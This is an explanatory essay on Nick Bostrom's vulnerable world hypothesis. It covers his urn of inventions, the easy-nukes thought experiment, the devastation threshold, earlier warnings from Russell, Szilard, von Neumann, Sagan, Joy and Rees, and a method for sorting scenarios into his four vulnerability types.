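# The vulnerable world hypothesis and its typology of civilizational vulnerabilities

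## What the vulnerable world hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the idea that, if people go on inventing things, they will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, put a working paper about it on his website in 2018. He discussed it on stage with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, in April 2019, in a conversation with the title *How civilization could destroy itself*. The finished article, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), came out in the November issue of the journal *Global Policy*. A shorter version for general readers followed in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021: Bostrom and van der Merwe, *How vulnerable is the world?*

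The article is mainly conceptual. Bostrom defines a term, sorts the ways a technology could ruin a civilization into four types, and asks what could protect against each. He does not estimate how likely any of them is.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it".

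So far people have drawn many balls, most of them white, and the overall effect has been hugely positive. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has drawn a black ball, but a ball can't be put back once it is drawn, and so, Bostrom writes, "Our strategy is to hope that there is no black ball."

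The words "that invents it" exclude some candidates. European ships and weapons were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, but those peoples had not invented them. The nearest cases of self-destruction are local, such as the Rapa Nui of Easter Island, who on Jared Diamond's account cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. The words "by default" also matter, because the later argument is that a civilization with different institutions might survive a black ball. The *Aeon* essay has only "invariably", which is too strong.

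Bostrom argues that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball because it has been lucky, and that wise technology policy had little to do with it. His main support is a thought experiment about nuclear weapons.

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed and went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. That difficulty is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons today and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

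Suppose the physics were different, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. What could Szilard do if he discovered this in 1933?

The hypothetical Szilard can try to keep his discovery secret. The real Szilard did try to stop his colleagues from publishing on chain reactions. But few physicists will keep quiet unless he tells them why they should, and telling them would reveal the secret. Meanwhile, physics advances, and soon a bright student can make the discovery that took a genius in 1933.

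So with Albert Einstein's help he reaches President Roosevelt, as he did in real life, and persuades him to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. The ban would face enormous legal and political resistance, and the government could not defend it properly because it would have to hide the reason for it. Bostrom had earlier named this kind of risk an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011), meaning a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

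If the ban goes through anyway, universities close their physics departments, and many clever, idle and resentful physicists start to wonder what the secret is. Some of them work it out. Some of those tell a friend to show that they are in the know, and someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret on principle. This last step has a precedent. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the writer, Howard Morland, thought the secrecy itself was dangerous.

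If *n* people know a secret and each has an independent chance *p* of releasing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a thousand people and a chance of one in two hundred each, the chance of a leak is more than 99 per cent. Even if no American ever talked, scientists in other countries would make the discovery themselves.

The remaining option is to restrict the materials. Hardly anyone would support a ban on glass, metal and batteries before the first attack, but many people would after bombs had destroyed a few cities. Metal is too basic to civilization to give up, but a government could outlaw making glass and seize panes, batteries and magnets. It would not find them all, because old glass would be scattered around for years and some people would have hidden batteries in time. Nihilists, extortionists, people curious to see what would happen, and people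 with a grievance would go on setting off bombs.

Bostrom sketches two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, with paid informers, police raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot for anyone caught with banned materials. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor and broken for anybody to build another bomb. Survivors would still remember how to make the bombs, and their descendants could build them again as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

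None of this is physically possible, but as Bostrom told Anderson, nobody could have known that before doing the relevant physics. Anderson reasonably objected that if nuclear explosions were that easy, they would surely have happened in nature, and Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but almost never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks on top of one another.

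That reply seems right but limited. It leaves open the possibility that some unknown technology is both easy to make and ruinous, and it doesn't indicate how likely that is. The nuclear case does support the point about luck, because the difficulty of enriching uranium is a fact of nature rather than a result of policy.

### The hypothesis, phrase by phrase

Loosely stated, the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

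"If technological development continues" makes the claim conditional. If the world stopped inventing tomorrow, it might never be devastated, and VWH could still be true. "At some point" sets no date, so another century without a disaster would be some evidence against the hypothesis but would not refute it, because the dangerous capabilities might come later. Because the definition concerns a *set* of capabilities, the danger can come from a combination of technologies that are harmless separately, as well as from a single invention.

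"Extremely likely" is a high bar, although Bostrom puts no number on it. A technology that brought a one-in-ten chance of devastation would be appalling, but it would not make VWH true. Many of the technologies that people worry about may well be gray in this sense, dangerous enough to justify a great deal of effort but not enough to make devastation extremely likely.

Read strictly, the "unless" clause covers only what happens if the world does *not* change its institutions enough, so it does not imply that changing them enough would make the world safe. Bostrom argues for that separately, and only for most vulnerabilities.

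### The semi-anarchic default condition

The default condition is roughly the way the world is now. Bostrom gives it three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, above all where states see their vital security interests at stake.
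- Diverse motives. There are a great many actors, both people and states, with the usual human range of motives. Many of them care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of world politics use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states. Bostrom's concept overlaps with theirs but is broader. He treats anarchy as a matter of degree (hence "semi") and tries not to take sides between the field's schools of thought. More importantly, he includes anarchy within states as well as between them. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder don't prevent every one. A society can survive that failure rate now, but it couldn't if every would-be murderer were able to destroy a city.

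The definition also implies four ways to avoid the outcome it describes, which Bostrom goes on to examine. One is to restrict technological development, so that the "if" clause is not met. The other three each change one feature of the default condition, by altering people's motives or by building extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance.

### What counts as devastation

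Civilizational devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. In a population of just over eight billion, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. This threshold is well below the outcome in the urn picture, where a black ball "destroys" civilization.

That share is more than double the share of humanity killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The economic threshold is just as far outside experience. Even the Great Depression probably shrank the world economy by no more than 15 per cent, and most of that loss was gone a few years later.

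The hypothesis sets its threshold for devastation below human extinction. Bostrom mentions a stronger version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), which holds that the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its potential. But he wants to know when the consequences of leaving the world as it is would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, and consequences short of extinction could be that bad. Someone who distrusts government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and someone who values national sovereignty might prefer even a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

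The choice of threshold affects how plausible the hypothesis is. Any existential catastrophe is at least as bad as the 15 per cent threshold, so if x-VWH is true, VWH is too. But VWH could be true without x-VWH, since a technology might reliably kill two billion people and leave the rest to rebuild. An argument that humanity would survive almost anything therefore counts against x-VWH but has little bearing on VWH.

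### Technology in the broad sense, and how vulnerabilities end

Bostrom uses "technology" to include not only machines but also scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and memes, provided that they are effective means of getting something done. In principle, a black ball could be a new way of organizing a criminal gang. This broad definition makes VWH easier to satisfy, since there are more balls in the urn. It also makes stopping technological development much harder, since that would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. Natural dangers, such as a barrage of meteors on course for Earth, are a separate matter, and better technology may be the remedy for some of them.

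A vulnerability can begin and end. In the easy nukes story, it begins when someone finds the easy method. The world then stays vulnerable permanently unless people develop an affordable way to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or technology regresses so far that nobody can make the bombs any more. Even after such a regress, the world might still be vulnerable if there are stockpiles of finished bombs.

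Stabilization is different from closing. The world is stable with respect to a vulnerability when it has left the default condition in a way that keeps the vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. The dangerous method still exists and still works, but something reliably stops people from using it. What that something has to be depends on the kind of vulnerability, and Bostrom distinguishes four:

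- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of its discovery is devastation that nobody intended.
- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can cause devastation and face incentives to use that ability, or to run the risk of it.
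- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors face incentives to do slightly damaging things whose combined effect is devastation.

The numbering is a little odd, but it separates the types by motive. A Type-1 vulnerability requires only a few people with very unusual motives, while both kinds of Type-2 involve incentives that would sway people with ordinary motives.

### What Bostrom does and does not assert

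Bostrom regards the truth of VWH as an open question, but adds that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". Bostrom and van der Merwe take the same position. The economist Robin Hanson, who criticized the working paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), noted that Bostrom had not claimed that our world is vulnerable. When Anderson asked him whether it is, Bostrom said that it was hard to tell. He thought there might well be black balls in the urn, but there might also be "golden balls" that protect against them, and he did not know in which order they would come out. He described himself as a "frightened optimist".

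The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is a claim about what happens by default. Bostrom does not say that civilization is doomed, and stabilization is possible at least in principle. He thinks VWH is one reason for more preventive policing and global governance, to be weighed against serious opposing reasons that he mostly leaves out of the article. He does not endorse the strongest remedies all things considered.

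Bostrom takes the strength of that one reason to want the world's institutions changed to be roughly proportional to the probability that VWH is true. His modest claim that it would be rash to dismiss the hypothesis therefore leaves the strength of the reason largely open. Someone who gives VWH a 20 per cent chance and someone who gives it 80 per cent can both accept that claim, but the second has about four times as much reason to want the change.

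## Earlier warnings, from Szilard and Russell to Joy and Rees

Many writers before Bostrom asked whether a civilization that keeps inventing things can last. They usually focused on a particular technology and often proposed a remedy. Up to the 1950s they worried mainly about what states would do, but by 2000 their main concern had shifted to what individuals might do.

### Russell's *Icarus*

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane described an attractive scientific future in *Daedalus*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* that governments and other dominant groups would use science to increase their own power.

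Russell's argument is mostly about organization rather than any single weapon. Industry produces more than people need to live on, and nations put much of the surplus into competing with each other. Telegraphs, railways and cheap newspapers let a few people at the centre direct millions. But nearly all this organization stops at national borders, so science strengthens the rivals and gives nobody the means to restrain them. He also mentioned in passing that bacteriology might let nations exterminate their enemies by disease.

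Russell's warning is closest to Bostrom's Type-2a, where powerful actors have incentives to do ruinous things, but Russell blamed passion more than incentives. He compared big business to football, where two teams could score many more goals by taking turns to kick the ball over both lines, but don't because each wants to win. He thought that if people pursued their own ends rationally, intelligence would almost be enough to make the world a paradise. A Type-2a vulnerability is worse than the problem Russell described, because its incentives can lead even calm, well-informed leaders who hate no one to do ruinous things.

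Russell's remedy was a world government. He expected that only force would establish one, perhaps through domination by the United States, and that it would be "at first cruel and despotic" before it slowly became tolerable. He also considered changing people's motives, joking that physiologists might kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence. The physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would rather win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. In his last sentence, he wondered whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable to a world government.

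### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in New York and Paris not to publish on whether fission releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

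Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie did not, and his group in Paris published in *Nature* in March and April 1939. The April paper estimated about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to keep secret his finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. American journals also began to hold back fission papers voluntarily. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption as too high, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water from Norway. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered, but publishing the American figure would have exposed it. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov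 noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The campaign failed when it needed every leading laboratory in several countries to agree, but partly succeeded during a war, when it needed only a few people and editors in one country. Even then it could only gain time, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies. Bostrom, following the historian David Holloway, thinks the Soviets would have managed without them within another year or two.

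Szilard later turned to a different remedy. In June 1945 he, James Franck and other scientists in Chicago argued in a report to the American government that neither secrecy nor cornering the uranium supply could prevent an arms race, and that safety would require an international agreement. He kept arguing for arms control and talks with the Soviet Union until his death in 1964. In Bostrom's terms, he was dealing throughout with a Type-2a danger, in which each state had reason to build the bomb because others might.

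### The House of Lords, November 1945

Russell returned to the subject less than four months after Hiroshima, this time with a specific technology in mind, in a speech to the House of Lords (Hansard 1945). He was certain that atomic bombs would quickly become much more destructive and much cheaper. He warned that armies could spray the countryside with radioactive material that would kill everything, even the insects. He also explained how a fission bomb might produce enough heat to set off the fusion of hydrogen, seven years before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb.

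Russell asked, "Is it possible for a scientific society to continue to exist", or must it destroy itself? He answered that if science continued, these weapons were bound to come, and they would ruin civilization unless the world abolished war. This has nearly the same form as the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH). He expected the only survivors to be a few people in outlying districts, too unscientific to make the weapons, which is very close to the pessimistic ending of the easy nukes story.

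Russell thought a ban that existed only on paper would be useless, because nobody could enforce it and a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying than by cheating. His reasoning is a good short account of the incentives in a Type-2a vulnerability. He wanted an international body that alone held the bomb and was strong enough to fight a great power, and he did not think the new United Nations was one. In the meantime, he would have told the Soviet Union how to make the bomb in return for real cooperation, and he wanted to do so soon because the secret would be valuable for only a few years.

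The speaker before Russell that day repeated a story about Texas saloons, where everyone was very polite because everyone had a gun and was quick on the draw. He said nations with atomic bombs might behave the same way, but he thought it too big a risk to take. Viscount Maugham, who spoke after Russell, wanted to put the bomb in the hands of "trustees", if necessary the United States alone. He added that it seemed impossible to take measures against all possible future inventions, so they could deal only with the secrets they knew about. Bostrom's article is about the future inventions that Maugham set aside.

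Russell was right about how destructive nuclear weapons would become, but so far they have not become as cheap as he expected, and only nine states have them. If anybody could have afforded to make a bomb, abolishing war between states would not have been enough to protect civilization. Russell also thought that either war or civilization had to end, but neither has ended in the eight decades since.

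### Von Neumann: a planet too small

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, discussed nuclear energy, automation and climate control together in *Can We Survive Technology*, written for *Fortune* magazine. He thought the trouble lay in the scale of technology as a whole. Societies had absorbed new powers in the past by spreading their activities over a larger area, but the effects of technology now covered the whole Earth, so there was nowhere left to spread. He wrote that for the explosives people would have by 1980, "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable."

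Von Neumann called the environment in which technology develops "undersized and underorganized". "Underorganized" comes close to Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition, although von Neumann was thinking of states and gave much less attention to policing individuals. Most of what he feared is therefore Type-2a. He also remarked that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he used this as evidence that governments could change the climate on purpose, perhaps to wage war. A present-day reader will instead think of Type-2b, in which many small harms add up.

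Von Neumann proposed the most modest remedy of all, a long sequence of "small, correct decisions" taken day by day or year by year. He saw no other option, because he did not want to restrain progress and he thought that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to separate them.

This is roughly what the world did. Governments signed treaties, set up inspections and installed hotlines, but no world government took charge of the bomb and no state gave up nuclear physics. Civilization survived past 1980 and past the peak of the Cold War arsenals, at about 70,000 warheads. That is some evidence for von Neumann's approach, but it is weak, because a run of small decisions that were *not* all correct, plus some luck, would have left the same record.

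### Sagan and the asteroids

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a technology meant to protect civilization could also endanger it. Sooner or later a large asteroid will be on course for Earth, and people will want to be able to deflect it. But anyone who can do that reliably can also steer a harmless asteroid into Earth. Since large impacts are very rare, Sagan thought the misuse of such a system might be the greater danger in the near term. He wanted astronomers to find and track the asteroids first, and governments to delay building a deflection system until the world's institutions could be trusted with it. In the long run he hoped people would settle other worlds, so that no single disaster could end the species.

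Steering an asteroid into Earth doesn't fit neatly into one of Bostrom's types. It takes a space programme, so it is far harder than making "easy nukes". The usual Type-2a incentives are also missing, because no state gains anything by devastating its own planet. Sagan was thinking of a madman in charge of a powerful state, who would be a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual with a government's resources. If only a handful of states could redirect an asteroid, devastation might be quite possible without being extremely likely.

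Sagan also imagined that many planets produce a technological species, which quickly discovers how to save and take lives on a vast scale. Some of these civilizations set limits on what may be done and survive the dangerous period, while others perish. He was already describing a general hazard of invention, with survival depending on institutions as well as luck.

### Joy and knowledge-enabled mass destruction

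By 2000 the worry was more about individuals than governments. Bill Joy (2000) warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, published in *Wired*, a magazine that was usually enthusiastic about such technologies. Joy worked inside the industry, as chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company.

Joy based his argument on a contrast with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large, conspicuous plants. He argued that the new technologies would need neither, and that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe this threat. He saw a still greater danger in the possibility that engineered organisms, small robots and nanomachines might copy themselves, so that one release could grow without further human effort.

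Joy was describing what the vulnerable world hypothesis calls a Type-1 vulnerability, with an element of Type-0 because he also worried about accidents with self-copying machines. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough is the weak point, since making a virus also takes equipment, supplies and practical skill. How fast those obstacles are falling is an empirical question, which Joy answered mostly by extrapolating from the growth of computing power.

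Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. The American decision to give up biological weapons, and the treaty that followed, encouraged him. He realized that relinquishment would require intrusive verification, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strict code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath. He also thought that time was short. The Pugwash conferences on arms control, which grew out of a manifesto by Russell and Einstein, began in 1957, and Joy called that "roughly 15 years too late" in a passage quoted in PrincetonInfo's *Manifest Technology*.

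### Rees's even odds

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States) in 2003. He covered engineered viruses, environmental damage, nuclear war and physics experiments that might go wrong. He put the odds that today's civilization will survive the century at "no better than 50-50". Many people have repeated this as a one-in-two chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell thought the odds too gloomy and had more faith in human ingenuity, "at least once the problems are recognised".

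The number is not an estimate of the probability that VWH is true either, because VWH includes no date and even odds are lower than "extremely likely".

In the month before his book came out, Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined a doomsday machine that millions of people could each set off independently by pressing a button, so that one irrational act, or even one mistake, would be enough. The arithmetic is the same as for leaked secrets. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in a given year, the chance of at least one press would be about 63 per cent in the first year and over 99 per cent within five.

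Rees suspected that the world might never reach that extreme, just as nobody can build a very tall house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause something on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks so far. A "fanatic or weirdo" with the mindset of someone who writes computer viruses could do it without an organized network. Repeated attacks that nobody could prevent might then corrode society until it regressed. The death toll in such a world might stay far below Bostrom's 15 per cent, in which case only the economic half of his threshold could be met.

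Most of this is Type-1. The exception is the possibility, which Rees discussed, that a particle accelerator might create a black hole that swallows everything, which would be Type-0. According to the South China Morning Post's *Doomsday prophet places bet against odds*, he put the likelihood of some such mishaps at one in a billion or lower.

Rees was less definite about remedies than Russell or Joy. According to a review on Universe Today, he asked for extra precautions in research rather than an end to it. He wrote that even if every nation passed good regulations, the chance of enforcing them seemed as small as it was for drug laws.

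### The bet with Pinker

Rees also offered a public bet on the website Long Bets that a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the money to go to charity.

Pinker argued partly from past attacks and accidents, which had been far smaller. A cult in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed none, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and a leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed 66. He also thought that very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise bombings and sabotage would happen in every city every day.

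COVID-19 killed far more than a million people in 2020, enough to meet the bet's threshold, but Rees would win only if the pandemic had started with a laboratory error. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who favours the laboratory explanation, reported that in 2022 they agreed on a way to decide. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

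When Ridley's article appeared in the *Spectator* on 7 December 2024, none of the eleven agencies had said so, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Ridley expected Pinker to win by default. Pinker wins on the agreed terms unless two agencies changed their position in the last weeks of that month. Yet Rees thought that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, the losing answer, and Pinker gave it a probability of 0.6. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 446* (2026) that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, still favoured a natural origin in the latest poll, at about the same rate as two years before.

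The bet is a poor test of VWH whoever wins. A million casualties is less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold. A leak from a professional laboratory, if that is what happened, would show that experts make terrible mistakes, but it wouldn't show that embittered loners can start a pandemic at home.

### What was new in 2019

By 2016, people who work on AI safety were discussing the idea of a general problem. One of them, Paul Christiano, named no particular machine or weapon in the title of his blog post *Handling destructive technology*. Bostrom's main contribution was to make the problem precise enough to argue about.

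Bostrom defined the danger and stated the condition under which it holds, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In his speech, Russell also attached a condition, warning of disaster unless war was abolished, but abolishing war would do nothing about the lone attackers Joy and Rees described. Bostrom's condition covers both war and lone attackers.

Bostrom also set a threshold for catastrophe, the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. The figure is arbitrary, but a given forecast falls either above or below it. Russell had feared the end of civilized mankind, Joy the extinction of the species and Rees the end of "our present civilisation", so a reader could hardly tell whether they disagreed about the risk or were describing different outcomes.

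"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" probably improves on these warnings most by separating easy destruction from bad incentives. Joy feared what a few abnormal people could do with cheap and powerful tools. Russell and Szilard feared what ordinary governments would do to each other, even if the tools stayed expensive. An international authority strong enough to defeat any army might still miss a man with a virus in his garage, and police who watched every garage would not stop two frightened governments from launching their missiles.

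## How to tell the four types of vulnerability apart

Bostrom's four types differ in who causes the damage and why, which largely determines what could prevent it. He defines each type separately and gives no procedure for classifying a new case, but his definitions and notes contain enough to build one.

The four types classify scenarios rather than technologies. Bostrom draws examples of three types from nuclear physics alone: easy nukes (Type-1), a safe first strike (Type-2a) and a bomb test that ignites the atmosphere (arguably Type-0). Biotechnology as a whole therefore has no type, but a scenario in which a graduate student can make a lethal, contagious virus from mail-order parts might have one. A scenario counts as a vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely by default.

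### Three questions, in order

1. Would the people who introduced the technology have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated and ordinarily careful, because they didn't realize how dangerous it was? If so, the vulnerability is Type-0.
2. If not, would a few people with very unusual motives be enough to cause the devastation? If so, it is Type-1.
3. If not, do ordinary incentives push actors towards the harm? If so, it is Type-2: 2a if one actor could devastate civilization alone, 2b if the harm exists only in the sum of what many actors do.

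The first question is whether coordination failed, because many unintended disasters are not Type-0. Bostrom stipulates that "inadvertent" devastation must come from bad luck, not from a failure to coordinate. Suppose two countries are racing to build a machine that both suspect might destroy the planet, and neither stops for fear that the other will finish first. If the machine does destroy the planet, that is an accident, but both countries would have stopped if they could have relied on each other to stop. Bostrom would call this Type-2a, with a risk of devastation in place of a deliberate attack. A good test for Type-0 is whether everyone involved would still have gone ahead if they could have made a binding agreement.

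Sometimes the type of a vulnerability is a matter of degree. Bostrom's clearest example of Type-0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter. He concedes that research funders may care more about satisfying curiosity than taxpayers do, and that countries compete for scientific prestige. A better coordinated world might therefore have built fewer particle accelerators, but it would presumably still have built some, so Type-0 seems the right label.

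The question about motives comes before the question about numbers because cases like easy nukes would otherwise be misclassified. It might take hundreds of bombers to devastate civilization, since each would destroy only a city or so, though Bostrom points out that they wouldn't have to coordinate. Anyone who first asked whether the harm comes only from many people's combined actions would put easy nukes in Type-2b, next to global warming. But hardly any of the people who could make a bomb would want to use it, and those few could be enough, whereas global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive cars did so. "A few people" therefore means few compared with the number who are able to act.

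Suppose one actor in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction for no ordinary reason. If only nine states have the weapon, the chance that any of them would use it this way is about 1 in 110,000. If a billion people have it, about a thousand of them would. A Type-1 vulnerability therefore requires the destructive ability to be widespread, but a Type-2a vulnerability can exist with just two superpowers, if the incentives would sway almost any government in their position.

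### Why the remedy depends on the type

In a Type-0 case, there is nobody to deter or arrest because everyone means well. More caution before the first use of a technology could help, whereas Bostrom thinks one actor's caution would do almost nothing about Type-1 or Type-2b vulnerabilities.

Threats and bargains work poorly against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because some members of the apocalyptic residual don't mind being caught or killed. Somebody has to stop them physically, and if one success is enough to kill billions, somebody has to stop every one of them. In Type-2b, most polluters respond to taxes and fines, and it doesn't matter if a few escape them, but governments first have to agree to impose them.

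In a Type-2a vulnerability, the dangerous actors are usually governments. They are few and can negotiate, but they have no reliable way to hold each other to an agreement. Better domestic policing doesn't give them one, and it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

A vulnerability can also change type as people learn about it. Suppose physicists cancel a cheap experiment after working out that it would destroy the planet. Nobody who knows their result would now run the experiment by mistake, so the Type-0 danger is largely over. But anyone who *wants* to destroy the planet now knows how, which makes the danger Type-1. If the experiment were expensive and promised a military advantage, the danger might become Type-2a instead. Bostrom makes the related point that the first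 actor's caution helps only if a rush of incautious actors doesn't follow.

### Three awkward cases

In a note, Bostrom suggests treating Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. Easy nukes might require hundreds of ill-intentioned people to cause a catastrophe, and a sufficiently deadly virus requires one. Type-0 requires none, because normally responsible people can cause the catastrophe by proceeding after an ordinary amount of scrutiny. Treating the two types as a continuum is a poor guide to action, because preventive policing is supposed to catch malicious people and Type-0 doesn't require any.

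Another case is the "runaway mob", which kills everyone it meets who refuses to join and so keeps growing. Bostrom puts it in Type-2b because people join to stay alive, which is a very ordinary motive, and each recruit makes the mob only slightly more dangerous. The killing can make it look like Type-1. Global warming is also Type-2b, but it needs a different remedy. Greenhouse gases take decades to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards, whereas they would have to stop a mob early, which might take much more surveillance and social control. Knowing the type therefore narrows down the remedies but doesn't always determine which one is needed.

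Regimes that kill their own populations are the hardest of the three cases to place. Today, mass murder would usually hurt the ruler by provoking revolts and crashing the economy. Bostrom imagines that an AI police force could put down any revolt and robots could replace the dead workers. He adds that the same technologies would probably weaken the motive for mass murder, since a ruler with such a police force could stay in power without killing anyone, and a rich automated economy could support everybody with a small share of its income.

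Bostrom calls governments killing their own citizens a special case of Type-2a, but it fails the test of whether one actor could devastate civilization alone. His threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. India and China each have between 17 and 18 per cent of the world's people, so either government would have to kill more than four fifths of its citizens to reach it. No other country has enough people. In Bostrom's case, several regimes reach the threshold together.

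A better test is whether a few powerful actors each do enormous damage or a great many actors each do a little. It classifies the murderous regimes as Bostrom does and still puts global warming in Type-2b. It leaves some cases in between unsettled, such as one in which fifty medium-sized countries each do 2 per cent of the damage. In those cases, it may be more useful to ask how many parties would have to agree to stop.

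### Accidents, and ignorance on a large scale

Comparing the typology with a classification that uses different criteria can help reveal gaps. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort man-made extinction risks by how many people it takes to produce them and by whether those people foresee or intend the harm. They draw the line between "few" and "many" at roughly a hundred thousand to a million people. The last column of the table gives the nearest of Bostrom's types.

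| Class | People involved | Attitude to the harm | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Few | Unaware of it | Type-0 |
| Accident | Few | Foresee it, don't intend it | Type-0 or Type-2a |
| Malicious | Few | Intend it | Type-1 |
| Latent | Many | Unaware of it | Type-0 |
| Commons | Many | Foresee it, don't intend it | Type-2b |
| Conflict | Many | Intend it | Usually Type-2a |

Conflict matches Type-2a only loosely because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count everyone who takes part in a war, while Type-2a depends on who decides to start it.

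Latent risks are easy to misclassify. People burned fossil fuels for many decades before they realized that this was changing the climate. If the climate had been so sensitive that the damage was already ruinous and irreversible by then, the vulnerability would have been Type-0, because even a perfectly coordinated world would have burned the fuels if it didn't know the danger. Most people would think of Type-2b because billions of small actions caused the damage, but Type-2b requires that people carry on after they know about it.

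Accidents fit the typology least well. If 500 laboratories each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting a virus that could kill billions escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 39 per cent in the first year and over 99 per cent within ten. Nobody here is malicious, so this isn't Type-1. If the scientists know the odds and continue for money or prestige, it isn't Type-0 either. Each laboratory could devastate civilization alone, which suggests Type-2a, although a university laboratory is not an obvious example of a "powerful actor". Type-2a still seems the best fit, because Bostrom's version of it includes imposing a risk on everyone else. In practice, the number of laboratories makes the case resemble Type-1, since an agreement among a few governments would be useless unless somebody also inspected all 500.

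### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a civilization could draw only white and gray balls and still collapse from their accumulated effects. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

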